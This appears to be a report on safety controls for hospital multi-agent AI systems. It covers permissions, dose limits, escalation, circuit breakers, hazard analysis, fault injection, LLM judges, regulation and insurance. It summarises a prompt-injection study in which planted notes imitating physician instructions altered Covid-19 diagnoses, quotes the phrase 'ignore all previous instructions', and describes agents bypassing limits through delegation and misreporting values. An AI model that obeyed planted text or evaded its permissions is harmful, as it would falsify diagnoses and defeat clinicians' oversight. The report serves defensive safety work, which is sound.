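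A complete form can still contain a wrong drug. An agent that confidently mishears "ibuprofen" will leave the uncertainty field blank, and an attacker can enter a false source. Ordinary software should therefore fill in the source, time and patient fields, and the agent should supply only the content. The main drawbacks are that record systems without these fields would need to be changed and that missing information would cause more interruptions.

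### Checks against the original evidence

A link to the source record is useful only if something checks it. Software can open the record and confirm that the patient, date and value match before the next agent acts. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, this kind of automatic rechecking was more reliable than telling agents to be careful.

The check blocks copying errors, outdated results and patient mix-ups, but it would still pass the nifedipine mistake because that mistake is in the note itself. To check opinions in the record, the hospital could use the defence by Sakib and colleagues, which compares them with the patient's findings.

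Checking each step is also not enough, because every agent can do its own part correctly while the group drifts from the original request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends separately checking the final output against the original task.

These checks take time and computing power, and they require access to more patient data. An agent that prioritises rooms, for example, would need to see X-rays only to check the fracture label. A hospital can avoid giving the agent that access by using a separate checking program that can read the X-ray but cannot change the record or place orders.

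### Permissions limited to the task

Pan and colleagues suggest describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its access as if it were an untrusted computer account. The note-writing agent could then save drafts but not order drugs. A separate program would enforce the restriction, because an agent that misunderstands its instructions, or follows an attacker's, may ignore a rule in its prompt.

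A restricted agent may bypass its limits by sending requests to an agent with more permissions. Suppose a scheduling agent can't order a sedative for a scan, but it can send requests to an ordering agent that can. If the ordering agent treats every request as legitimate, the scheduling agent can get the sedative ordered despite its restriction. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The hospital can prevent it by reducing an agent's permissions each time it takes on a delegated task, and by rechecking the original authorisation just before any important action. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions in some hierarchies, even as the agents completed more tasks.

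Permissions don't stop an agent from making mistakes in the work it is allowed to do. The list agent must be able to edit medication lists, so it can still enter nifedipine by mistake. Narrow permissions also need regular maintenance, and a missing permission can block legitimate work in an emergency.

### A redesigned workflow under attack

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) tested how much protection such restrictions provide. He used TRiSM (AI Trust, Risk and Security Management), a framework from the research firm Gartner, to redesign an application that writes medical reports. The patients were invented, but the chest X-rays came from a public collection. He ran the tests in May and June 2026 on five small, inexpensive language models.

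In the original design, one agent had access to every tool and all the data. The application built the agent's instructions from copies of records stored on the user's device, where the user could change them. It also reused a single conversation for every request, so an attacker could extract another patient's report.

The redesign divided the work among four agents. The first, a router, chose the agents and tools for each case without seeing patient data. The second found the patient's records, the third compared X-rays, and the fourth wrote the report. The server assembled the instructions, and each agent started afresh for every request. Each agent could call only the tools on a set list, and software blocked and logged all other calls. A filter screened each request for phrases typical of planted instructions.

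Kearns wrote 20 attacks for each of three routes and ran each attack once per model. Kearns tested the original design on all three routes (300 attacks) and the redesign on two of them (200 attacks).

| Route | Successful attacks, original design | Successful attacks, redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Text planted in X-ray records that the system retrieves | 31% | 10% |
| Text planted in the patient's clinical notes | 42% | 25% |
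| Changes to the request on the user's device | 59% | Not tested |

Kearns did not test the third route against the redesign because the server no longer used the data that the attacker could change. The redesign had removed the route, so there is no measured success rate for it.

The averages hide a large difference between the attackers' goals. This table covers the two routes that both designs faced.

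| Attacker's goal | Attempts on each design | Successes, original design | Successes, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the Covid-19 result through clinical notes | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| Change the Covid-19 result through retrieved records | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| Reveal data or hidden instructions | 70 | 9 | 3 |
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace the report's content | 25 | 10 | 0 |

Of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesign, 32 changed the Covid-19 result or its probability. The other three revealed technical details, such as the system's instructions, but no patient records. The redesign withholds the access an attacker needs to obtain patient data or use a forbidden tool. However, an attacker can still cause a false diagnosis through the report-writing agent alone, because that agent has to read clinical notes and state a diagnosis.

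The most successful attacks imitated clinical authority. Two planted notes, written as a physician's instruction to report a particular probability of Covid-19, worked against all five models in both designs. The filter rejected only two of the 20 attacks through clinical notes, both crude commands such as "ignore all previous instructions".

Retrieved records may have become less dangerous because their content now reached the report-writing agent only through the X-ray agent's structured output, whereas clinical notes still reached it directly. This would support structured hand-offs, but Kearns did not record how each agent handled the planted text, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

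The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each change. In 43 attempts, an attack succeeded against the original design but not the redesign. The filter accounts for at most six of these and the list of permitted tools for another six, but the logs don't show why the other 31 failed against the redesign. Five attacks worked only against the redesign, perhaps by chance. Kearns suggests testing a single agent with the same protections, which would show whether dividing the work among several agents added anything.

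With the added security, the share of accurate reports in the absence of attacks rose from 72.5% to 86.5%. The median time per report rose by 5 to 72 seconds, depending on the model and type of report. The cost rose by at most 20% for four of the models and by up to 51% for the fifth.

These results probably make the redesign look better than it is, because Kearns did not try attacks adapted to its defences. He also scored every attack himself, knowing which design it targeted, and sorted the attacks by goal only after seeing the results.

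One proposal for protecting the diagnosis is to have ordinary software copy results from trusted tools into the report after the language model has finished. A planted note could then no longer change those results. The software would also compare the model's written summary with the tool's result and send any disagreement to a person. Nobody has tested this yet, and it would work only for results from a reliable tool, not for a doctor's interpretation of symptoms.

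### Fixed limits on dangerous actions

A fixed limit is a rule in ordinary software that no agent can change or override, such as a maximum single dose for each drug. In the UCSF overdose, the order came to about 6,160 mg of an antibiotic instead of 160 mg. The doctor could dismiss the warning, but a fixed limit would have blocked the order. It would have worked equally well against an attacker, because a planted note could not change the limit.

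The rule checks only the size of the dose, so it would accept a normal dose of the wrong drug. It would also accept a dose that is safe for most patients but dangerous for one with failing kidneys, unless the rule accounts for kidney function. Several acceptable doses can add up to an overdose, so the software also needs to limit the total over time, which would also catch many duplicate orders.

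Limits will block some correct orders. For example, some poisonings require antidote doses that would be dangerous for anyone else. A hospital therefore needs a way to make exceptions, perhaps if a second clinician agrees. If exceptions become routine, people will start to dismiss the limit, as they already do with some warnings.

### Human approval and the choice of cases to escalate

Human approval is most valuable just before an irreversible step such as an injection, because it may be the last chance to use evidence that the agents lack, including what the clinician can learn from the patient. But clinicians often accept wrong advice, especially when they have too much to review.

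*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds that limit, the hospital slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds staff. Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent and reverse its actions, not only to approve or reject each request. Routine, reversible decisions can go ahead without review, so the hospital needs a reliable way to choose which cases a person sees.

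*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents make this choice in stages, imitating nurses, physicians and specialists. In its system, TAO, one agent decides which kinds of expertise a case needs and another assigns the experts to three tiers. The first tier has up to three agents, the second up to two and the third only one.

Each agent rates the case's risk from low to critical, states its confidence and reasons, and recommends whether to escalate the case. If any agent requests escalation, or the tier as a whole agrees to it, the next tier can accept or refuse the case. In the reported runs, the second tier accepted 85% of requests and the third about 70%. A final agent reads all the opinions and makes the decision, and the system can request human review.

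TAO has two weak points. It chooses its experts at the start and cannot add any later, so if it underestimates a case and leaves the next tier empty, a request for escalation has no effect. A higher tier can also refuse a case that it should have taken, although the request still reaches the last agent.

The system sent cases for human review more often when the last agent was confident, mainly because it had rated them high-risk. This uses doctors' time sensibly, but it offers little protection if an agent confidently classifies a dangerous case as safe, as agent A does with the fracture.

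Kim and colleagues compared TAO with ten other methods, including single agents, votes and debates. These results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Benchmark | What it tests | TAO | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Appropriate answers to risky medical prompts | 64.6% | 60.6% |
| SafetyBench | Questions about physical and mental health | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| Medical Triage | Choices that match a given ethical principle | 62.0% | 57.1% |
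| MM-SafetyBench | Resistance to images designed to elicit unsafe advice | 90.3% | 89.2% |

The largest gain with any model was 8.2 percentage points, on the red-teaming test with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Several other gains are smaller than the reported margins of error. On a fifth benchmark, MedSafetyBench, the paper says that lower scores are safer but marks the highest scores as the best. If lower scores are safer, TAO did worse than all ten alternatives with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

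When the researchers removed one tier of agents at a time, the MedSafetyBench score fell most without the first tier and least without the third. They conclude that the first tier matters most. However, the first tier had three agents and the third had only one, so the number of agents removed may explain part of the difference. Putting the strongest models in the first tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier, and better than saving them for the third. This makes sense if the first tier settles most cases, because few would then reach a strong model in the third.

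In the clinician evaluation, six doctors judged 20 triage scenarios and then reviewed TAO's handling of them. TAO alone was right in eight cases (40%), compared with an average of 51.8% for the doctors. The doctors' feedback corrected four of TAO's answers and introduced no new errors, which raised its accuracy to 60% but left eight answers wrong. The doctors agreed moderately well on whether a case needed human oversight, but poorly or not at all on whether the final recommendation was appropriate and whether TAO had addressed the safety risks.

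In a small test, TAO took an average of 19 seconds per case, compared with less than four for a single model. It cost about six times as much, though only about a tenth of a cent per case. The benchmarks mostly measured whether TAO's answers were safe. In the test that came closest to measuring whether it contains errors, some of its agents were instructed to play down risks and resist escalation. TAO's score fell as more agents were given these instructions, but stayed above the scores of two other multi-agent systems.

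### Disconnecting an agent and carrying on without it

A circuit breaker is software that cuts off an agent when warning signs pass a set threshold, for example when staff reject too many of its outputs. Pan and colleagues recommend a graded response that starts with extra logging, then pauses the agent, asks a person to confirm its actions, blocks those actions, and finally isolates the agent completely. In MedSentry, isolating a malicious agent recovered between a third and three-quarters of the lost performance.

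A circuit breaker works best against sudden failures, such as a software update that makes agent A label every fracture as simple. It may never react to an agent with a steady 2% error rate, because that rate looks normal. If the threshold is too low, the breaker will disconnect agents that are working properly, and an attacker could trigger it to shut down the department's triage system.

Stopping one agent may not stop the work it has delegated. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that shutting down an agent also stop any agents it has started, and that those agents have time limits in case the shutdown signal fails.

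The hospital then needs a safe fallback that doesn't depend on the disconnected agent. If agent A stops, agents B and C must not treat a missing label as "simple". They could instead assume that every fracture may be complex until a doctor has read the X-ray. Stopping everything is not always safe. If an agent adjusts the flow of a drug that supports a patient's blood pressure, cutting off the drug could be fatal, so it may be safer to keep the last approved rate and call a nurse at once.

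A fallback that uses the same model or the same false record as the original system can fail for the same reason. It can also fail because there are too few staff or they are out of practice. Having staff make some decisions themselves during normal operation helps them maintain their skills, but the agents then save less time.

### Recalling everything derived from an error

If the hospital discovers that the patient never took nifedipine, it needs to correct the scribe's note and any later records based on it. The source fields in later hand-offs let software trace the error from the note to the medication list, then to the check on the blood thinner, and then to any discharge summary that relied on that check. The software can mark each of these as suspect, alert the clinicians responsible and rerun the agents with the right drug.

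The number of affected outputs can grow quickly. If four agents use the note, and four more use each new output, the error reaches 20 outputs after two hand-offs and 84 after three. Clinicians can't review all of them at once, so the software should rank them by possible harm, starting with those about drugs that the patient hasn't yet received.

Staff also need to correct the false note before they clear any agent's memory, or the agent may read the error again.

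A recall misses any copy that isn't linked to its source, such as a drug name that a doctor retyped, a printed letter or a conversation with another hospital. It also can't reverse treatment already given. To make recalls possible, the hospital has to keep detailed records of every hand-off for as long as an error might matter, which takes storage and creates another collection of sensitive data to protect.

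### What two checks would do in the emergency department

Suppose the fracture network handles 1,000 cases a day and agent A mislabels 2% of them, or 20 cases. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

The first check is a program that reads the X-ray again. It misses 30% of the wrong labels, so six get through. The second compares the label with the nurse's examination of the leg. If it misses half of those six, three wrong labels remain, which is 0.3% of all cases:

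0.02 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.003

Now suppose the second check is another program that reads the same X-ray. It has trouble with the same images as the first, so it misses 80% of the errors that the first one missed:

0.02 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0048

About 4.8 wrong labels a day (0.48%) now get through, 60% more. The supplier's figures might not show the difference, because both versions of the second check could miss 50% of all wrong labels. The figure that matters is the share it misses of the errors that have already passed the first check. Buying the two programs from different companies may not be enough to prevent them from missing the same errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

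Both calculations assume that staff respond correctly to every alarm. Suppose each check also raises a false alarm on 5% of correct labels, and the second check applies only to cases that passed the first.

| | First check | Second check, nurse's examination | Second check, same X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels caught per day | 14 | 3 | 1.2 |
| False alarms per day | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 22% | 6% | 2.5% |

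With the nurse's examination as the second check, staff receive about 113 alarms a day, of which 96 are false. At five minutes per alarm, all 113 take more than nine hours of staff time. The second check accounts for about four of those hours and catches three errors.

The extra alarms could even make patients less safe. Suppose that with only the first check, staff respond correctly to 95% of real alarms. They miss 0.7 of the 14 wrong labels it catches each day, and the check misses another six, so 6.7 get through. Now suppose the second check overwhelms staff, and they respond correctly to only 70% of real alarms. They miss 5.1 of the 17 wrong labels that the checks catch, and both checks miss another three, so 8.1 get through. The second check does more harm than good if it causes staff to miss more than about 22% of real alarms, or 12.5% if it reads the same X-ray.

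False alarms also delay care. If every alarm holds up a patient for 20 minutes, the 96 patients with false alarms wait a total of 32 hours a day, and some of them may need urgent surgery. The hospital can reduce this harm by letting reversible steps continue during the review. For instance, a patient could keep their place in the queue for a room while the network holds back only a decision to cancel an operation.

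A less sensitive second check may therefore protect more patients. Suppose the hospital adjusts the comparison with the nurse's examination so that it misses 70% of the errors that reach it instead of half, but raises false alarms on only 1% of correct labels. The comparison then adds about 11 alarms a day instead of 50. If staff can still respond correctly to 95% of real alarms, about five wrong labels a day get through. That is fewer than with the first check alone, or with the more sensitive second check when its alarms overwhelm staff.

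## How to test and monitor a network and assign responsibility

A hospital can't tell whether a network is safe by testing each agent or barrier separately. In the emergency department example, the value of the second check depended on which errors got past the first, and testing either check alone would not show this.

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* describes a network of top-rated agents that diagnosed poorly. GPT-4o ordered the tests, GPT-4.1 interpreted the results and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the diagnosis. Gemini had been right about ten percentage points more often when it did all three steps alone, although on a different half of the cases. Only two of the 25 other multi-agent systems and one of the eight single agents diagnosed less accurately than the network.

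One possible reason is how the researchers chose GPT-4o. They scored each model by dividing the share of recommended test types it covered by the number of tests it ordered, and GPT-4o scored highest while covering 64% of the types. This measure favors models that order fewer tests, and across all the systems it did not correlate significantly with diagnostic accuracy. An agent can therefore score well on its own evaluation and still leave the next agent without a result it needs. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle missing results better.

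### Two ways to find hazards on paper

Suppose a medication-summary agent lists each patient's current drugs, and a prescribing agent checks new orders against the list. A surgeon pauses a patient's warfarin, a blood thinner, the day before an urgent operation. The summary agent leaves warfarin out because it was designed to list only active prescriptions. The prescribing agent finds no conflict on the list and orders an anti-inflammatory painkiller. But warfarin keeps working for days after the last dose, and the painkiller adds to the risk of bleeding. Both agents worked correctly and would pass their own tests.

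Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from component faults. Analysts list the ways each part can fail and rate each failure by severity, likelihood and ease of detection, as *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* describes. Many teams score each factor from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. A high detection score means the failure is hard to notice. The scores here are illustrative.

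| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary agent omits an active drug | 8 | 4 | 7 | 224 |
| Connection delivers yesterday's list | 6 | 4 | 6 | 144 |
| Summary agent writes milligrams instead of micrograms | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| Prescribing agent overlooks an interaction with a listed drug | 8 | 2 | 3 | 48 |

The hospital can use the products to decide where to start, but the most dangerous failure ranks only third, so the hospital should also review every failure with a very high severity score. The warfarin case is missing from the table because no component failed. The hospital would come closer to finding it with Pan and colleagues' version of FMEA for AI networks, which includes facts lost in summaries.

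In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts start from the harm they want to prevent, here serious bleeding or another drug injury. They map who controls what and what information each controller receives, then consider how each action could be unsafe. For the prescribing agent's orders, the analysis might look like this.

| Unsafe action | Example | How it could happen with both agents working as designed |
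|---|---|---|
| Ordering a drug when it is dangerous | A painkiller that promotes bleeding while warfarin is still active | The list leaves out paused drugs |
| Not ordering a drug the patient needs | Warfarin never restarts after the operation | The prescribing agent renews only drugs on the list |
| Ordering at the wrong time | A second dose too soon after the first | The list updates at night, so a dose given at noon is missing |
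| Continuing too long or stopping too soon | A five-day antibiotic course lasts ten days | The list gives the drug but not the start date |

The analysts can turn each row into a requirement. For the first row, the list must include paused drugs with the date of the last dose, and the prescribing agent must not order a drug that affects bleeding unless it has this information. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* explains that engineers created STPA partly to catch unsafe interactions between parts that have not failed. But STPA does not estimate how likely each problem is, so a hospital has reason to use both methods.

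Radiotherapy departments have the most relevant experience. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes a clinic that applied STPA to a treatment system combining several vendors' products. Seven physicists and dosimetrists (specialists who plan radiation doses) began the analysis before the first treatment and continued it through the first year of use, so they could add what they learned in practice. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) had specialists use four language models to suggest further failures in a radiotherapy planning workflow.

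In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) applied STPA to doctors working with diagnostic AI. They identified both excessive reliance on the system and unwarranted rejection of its advice as hazards. One of their safety constraints, that clinicians must not rely too heavily on the system, only restates the first hazard. To test it, a hospital would need a measurable limit, such as a maximum share of deliberately wrong recommendations that doctors may accept. None of these studies analysed a hand-off between two clinical agents.

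### How to run a fault-injection test

The hazard analysis gives the hospital a list of errors to plant. Waiting for them to occur naturally is a poor alternative, because many faults between agents are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out. The hospital should run the test on a copy of its system, with no connection to patient care:

1. Choose cases that the network handles correctly, and check the steps as well as the answers.
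2. Plant one error with the smallest possible change. Yu and colleagues, for example, told their error-planting model to change a concrete detail and leave unrelated content alone. Also prepare a harmless edit, such as different formatting, to see whether the agents react to any change at all.
3. Insert the error at one point in the network, then repeat the case with the error at each other point. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that can interfere with messages, tools and calls to the model, and that marks each planted fault in the log.
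4. Compare each faulty run with a clean run of the same case.
5. Record whether the next agent adopted the error, how many hand-offs the error crossed, whether any agent detected it and whether the network recovered.
6. Repeat the test with a false entry that every agent reads, and then with a tester who can see the result and rewrite the error.

The measurements in step 5 can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose the hospital removes a penicillin allergy from the summary in 100 cases, with these invented results.

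| | Wrong order | Right order |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing agent reported a problem | 20 | 30 |
| Prescribing agent reported nothing | 40 | 10 |

The agent detected the error in 50 cases but corrected its order in only 30 of them. The adoption rate was 60%. In the last ten cases, the agent may have chosen a safe antibiotic for an unrelated reason, which would not count as recovery. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that agents may obtain evidence of an error without using it. Wang and colleagues found that the multi-agent system Magentic-One detected problems in 41% of its failed runs but did not respond effectively.

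A small test can't rule out rare errors. To be 95% confident that a dangerous error occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, the hospital would need about 3,000 independent cases without one. Even then, the result would apply only to cases like those in the test.

### Can AI judges detect the planted errors?

Reading thousands of runs takes a long time, so developers often use language models as judges. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested six of them. The study started with 193 correct runs in MedAgentBench, a simulated patient record system, and produced 416 altered copies with one error each. Ghafouri scored the judges by

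discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching correct runs flagged

A judge that flags everything scores zero on this measure. When the judges saw only the final answer, they scored about zero on errors that left the answer unchanged, while flagging 56% of correct runs. When they saw every step, they scored 0.75 overall. After the agent's actions, the most useful evidence was the record system's actual responses, which added 0.39 to the score. The agent's own reasoning did not help overall, and it made the judges worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value.

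This table compares the judges with the benchmark's own grader and with a program that checked each step against fixed rules.

| Planted error | Number | Caught by grader | Caught by rule-based program | Caught by most judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
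| All eight types | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

An agent that orders potassium without first checking the patient's level could therefore pass the benchmark every time. The rule-based program and a majority vote of the judges together caught 97% of the errors without using the benchmark's reference answers, which a hospital would not have for real patients.

Using more judges helped little. All six together scored about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best one alone, because they tended to miss the same errors. MedGemma, a medical model, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses that the other five judges caught. False alarms would also be a problem in daily use. If 1% of runs contained an error, only about a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

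Ghafouri inserted the errors into finished runs, so no agent could adopt or correct them. The study therefore measures detection but not spread or recovery. The tasks were short, and no clinician reviewed the severity ratings.

### Following one case from start to finish

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Component Testing* that testers should judge the whole sequence of steps, or "trajectory". Their example is a patient who reports a new symptom after an operation. They invented the case and its time limit to show how the method works, so neither is evidence about real agents.

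| What happens | What is wrong | What a monitor should do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent retrieves kidney test results from 105 minutes ago | The limit for medication decisions is 60 minutes | Block the case until new results arrive |
| The agent classifies the symptom as routine discomfort | It gives a different classification when the patient's message is reworded | Flag the inconsistency |
| The agent drafts advice on changing medication | It doesn't alert clinical staff | Send the case to a person |
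| The agent records the case as resolved | It doesn't record which results it used | Flag the gap |
| A follow-up task joins the nurses' queue with low priority | It misses the shift handover | Alert staff to the delay |

The rows after the first show what would happen if nobody enforced the block. Each component could pass its own tests, because the record system returns valid data, the classifier meets its accuracy target, and the message reads well.

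The early block might give false reassurance. Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that the agent would fail to alert staff even with fresh results, so it could make the same dangerous mistake once new results arrived. Testers should therefore repeat the case with current results to see whether the later monitors work without the first one.

### What to record after deployment

A test result applies only to the version tested. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a model, its instructions, its tools or the workflow, and retesting whatever the change affects. In a network, the agents to retest include some that have not changed. If a supplier changes the summary agent to write shorter summaries, the hospital has to retest the prescribing agent too.

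The log should show the permissions each agent used, any human decisions and the outcome, as well as the records investigators need after an incident. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI-assisted safety tool and identified two ways such a log can mislead. The tool might not record a call to the model, or two outputs might come from different model versions without anyone noticing.

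The hospital also needs to count hand-offs so that it can calculate an error rate. Six errors in 6,000 hand-offs is a lower rate than four in 2,000.

### When to shut an agent down

Some events justify stopping an agent immediately, such as an order for the wrong patient, an attempt to use a tool outside its task, an unapproved model version, a gap in the log, or a dangerous answer to a test case it used to get right. Mirto and colleagues also argue that monitors should block any action that breaks a firm safety rule, however rare such actions have been.

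For less serious errors, the hospital can base shutdowns on the rate at which staff reject an agent's outputs, but it has to trade off false alarms against delay. Suppose staff review 100 of the summary agent's outputs a day and normally reject 2%. If five rejections in a day trigger a shutdown, the hospital will shut down a normal agent by chance about 19 times a year. A threshold of eight would reduce this to about once in three years, but if the rejection rate tripled to 6%, the hospital would take an average of four days to shut the agent down. It could use both thresholds, with extra checks after five rejections and a shutdown after eight.

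Staff need a plan for working without the agent. If it writes 200 medication summaries a day and a pharmacist needs six minutes to write each one, replacing it takes 20 hours of pharmacist time a day. The hospital should decide in advance which patients come first, such as those about to receive a new drug, and which tasks can wait. Staff also need direct access to the original records, a clear notice when the summaries stop, and regular practice working without them.

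Restarting the agent can also be risky. If a nurse gave a drug during the shutdown and recorded it on paper, the prescribing agent could order a second dose. Before the restart, staff should enter the paper records and cancel or review any requests left in the queue. They should then watch the agent closely for the first few hours.

### Reporting errors beyond the hospital

A single hospital may see too few errors to recognise a pattern. In August 2026, the patient safety organisation ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network to AI errors, as Taylor (2026) reported in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*. US health care organisations and clinicians can report wrong outputs and unsafe behaviour by AI systems confidentially and for free, including errors that staff caught before they reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found and may warn manufacturers,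 hospitals and regulators.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. ECRI did not count how often respondents used the tools, so these figures are not error rates. That 35% were unsure suggests many errors would go unreported.

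A report about a network is most useful if it names every agent involved and includes the hand-offs between them.

### What regulators require

Regulators already expect manufacturers to monitor AI medical devices after release. According to Mirto and colleagues, the EU's Medical Devices Regulation legally requires monitoring and documentation. Separate, non-binding EU guidance explains how the regulation fits with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but those under the Medical Devices Regulation still apply.

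The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes in advance how it will modify an AI device and test the changes. Mirto and colleagues report that the FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use is still a non-binding draft.

Their summary of these rules includes no specific provision for a network that a hospital assembles from separately supplied agents. A manufacturer could follow its plan, test an update to the summary agent and release it without anyone checking how it affects another company's prescribing agent. Some agents, such as one that only books appointments, may not count as medical devices. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that approval of each product covers the combination.

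### Who is responsible for an injury

Suppose the patient in the warfarin example bleeds after taking the painkiller. The developer of the summary agent may bear some responsibility if it did not explain that the list excludes paused drugs. The developer of the prescribing agent may also be responsible if it assumed the list was complete. The hospital connected the two products and was best placed to test them together. A doctor who approved the order could have asked about blood thinners, but nothing in the list showed that a drug was missing. How a court would divide responsibility depends on local law, the contracts and what each party knew.

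Clinicians may get more than their share of the blame. Xie and colleagues cite research on human-AI teams in which the humans tended to take responsibility for failures, while the whole team got credit for successes. They describe proposals to divide responsibility in advance among developers, hospitals and clinicians, and to protect the logs from tampering.

Contracts matter most when the agents belong to different organisations, because then no single organisation controls the whole network, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out. The hospital's contracts should specify who must announce updates, who must supply logs after an incident and who may disconnect an agent.

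### What the new insurance exclusions change

Insurance exclusions can change who pays for an injury without changing who is responsible for it. Until recently, many policies covered AI errors because they did not exclude them. According to a legal commentary in the National Law Review, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. One of them excludes bodily injury. Many leading insurers have applied to use the new wording.

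AI exclusions in malpractice policies could matter more to hospitals than those in general liability policies, which usually exclude professional services already. One insurer, Hamilton Select, has an exclusion for professional liability claims that involve the insured's use of generative AI in any way. Another, Berkley, has introduced an exclusion for any claim arising from anyone's use of AI.

The commentary describes an AI scribe that invents an important detail, which leads to a fatal misdiagnosis. If a doctor read the note and missed the error, the case is an ordinary malpractice claim, and the professional liability policy should cover it unless it has an AI exclusion. If the note triggered a prescription or a triage decision with no human involved, cover is less certain. A cyber policy may not help, because most cover security and privacy failures. The AI supplier's insurance might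 pay, but the hospital's contract with the supplier may limit how much the hospital can recover. A hospital that removes a human check from its network could therefore lose insurance cover as well as a barrier to errors.

Insurers also ask about AI use when a hospital applies for a policy, and an inaccurate answer could give them grounds to cancel the policy after a serious claim. The Imprivata survey found that unapproved AI tools are common, so many hospitals may struggle to answer accurately.
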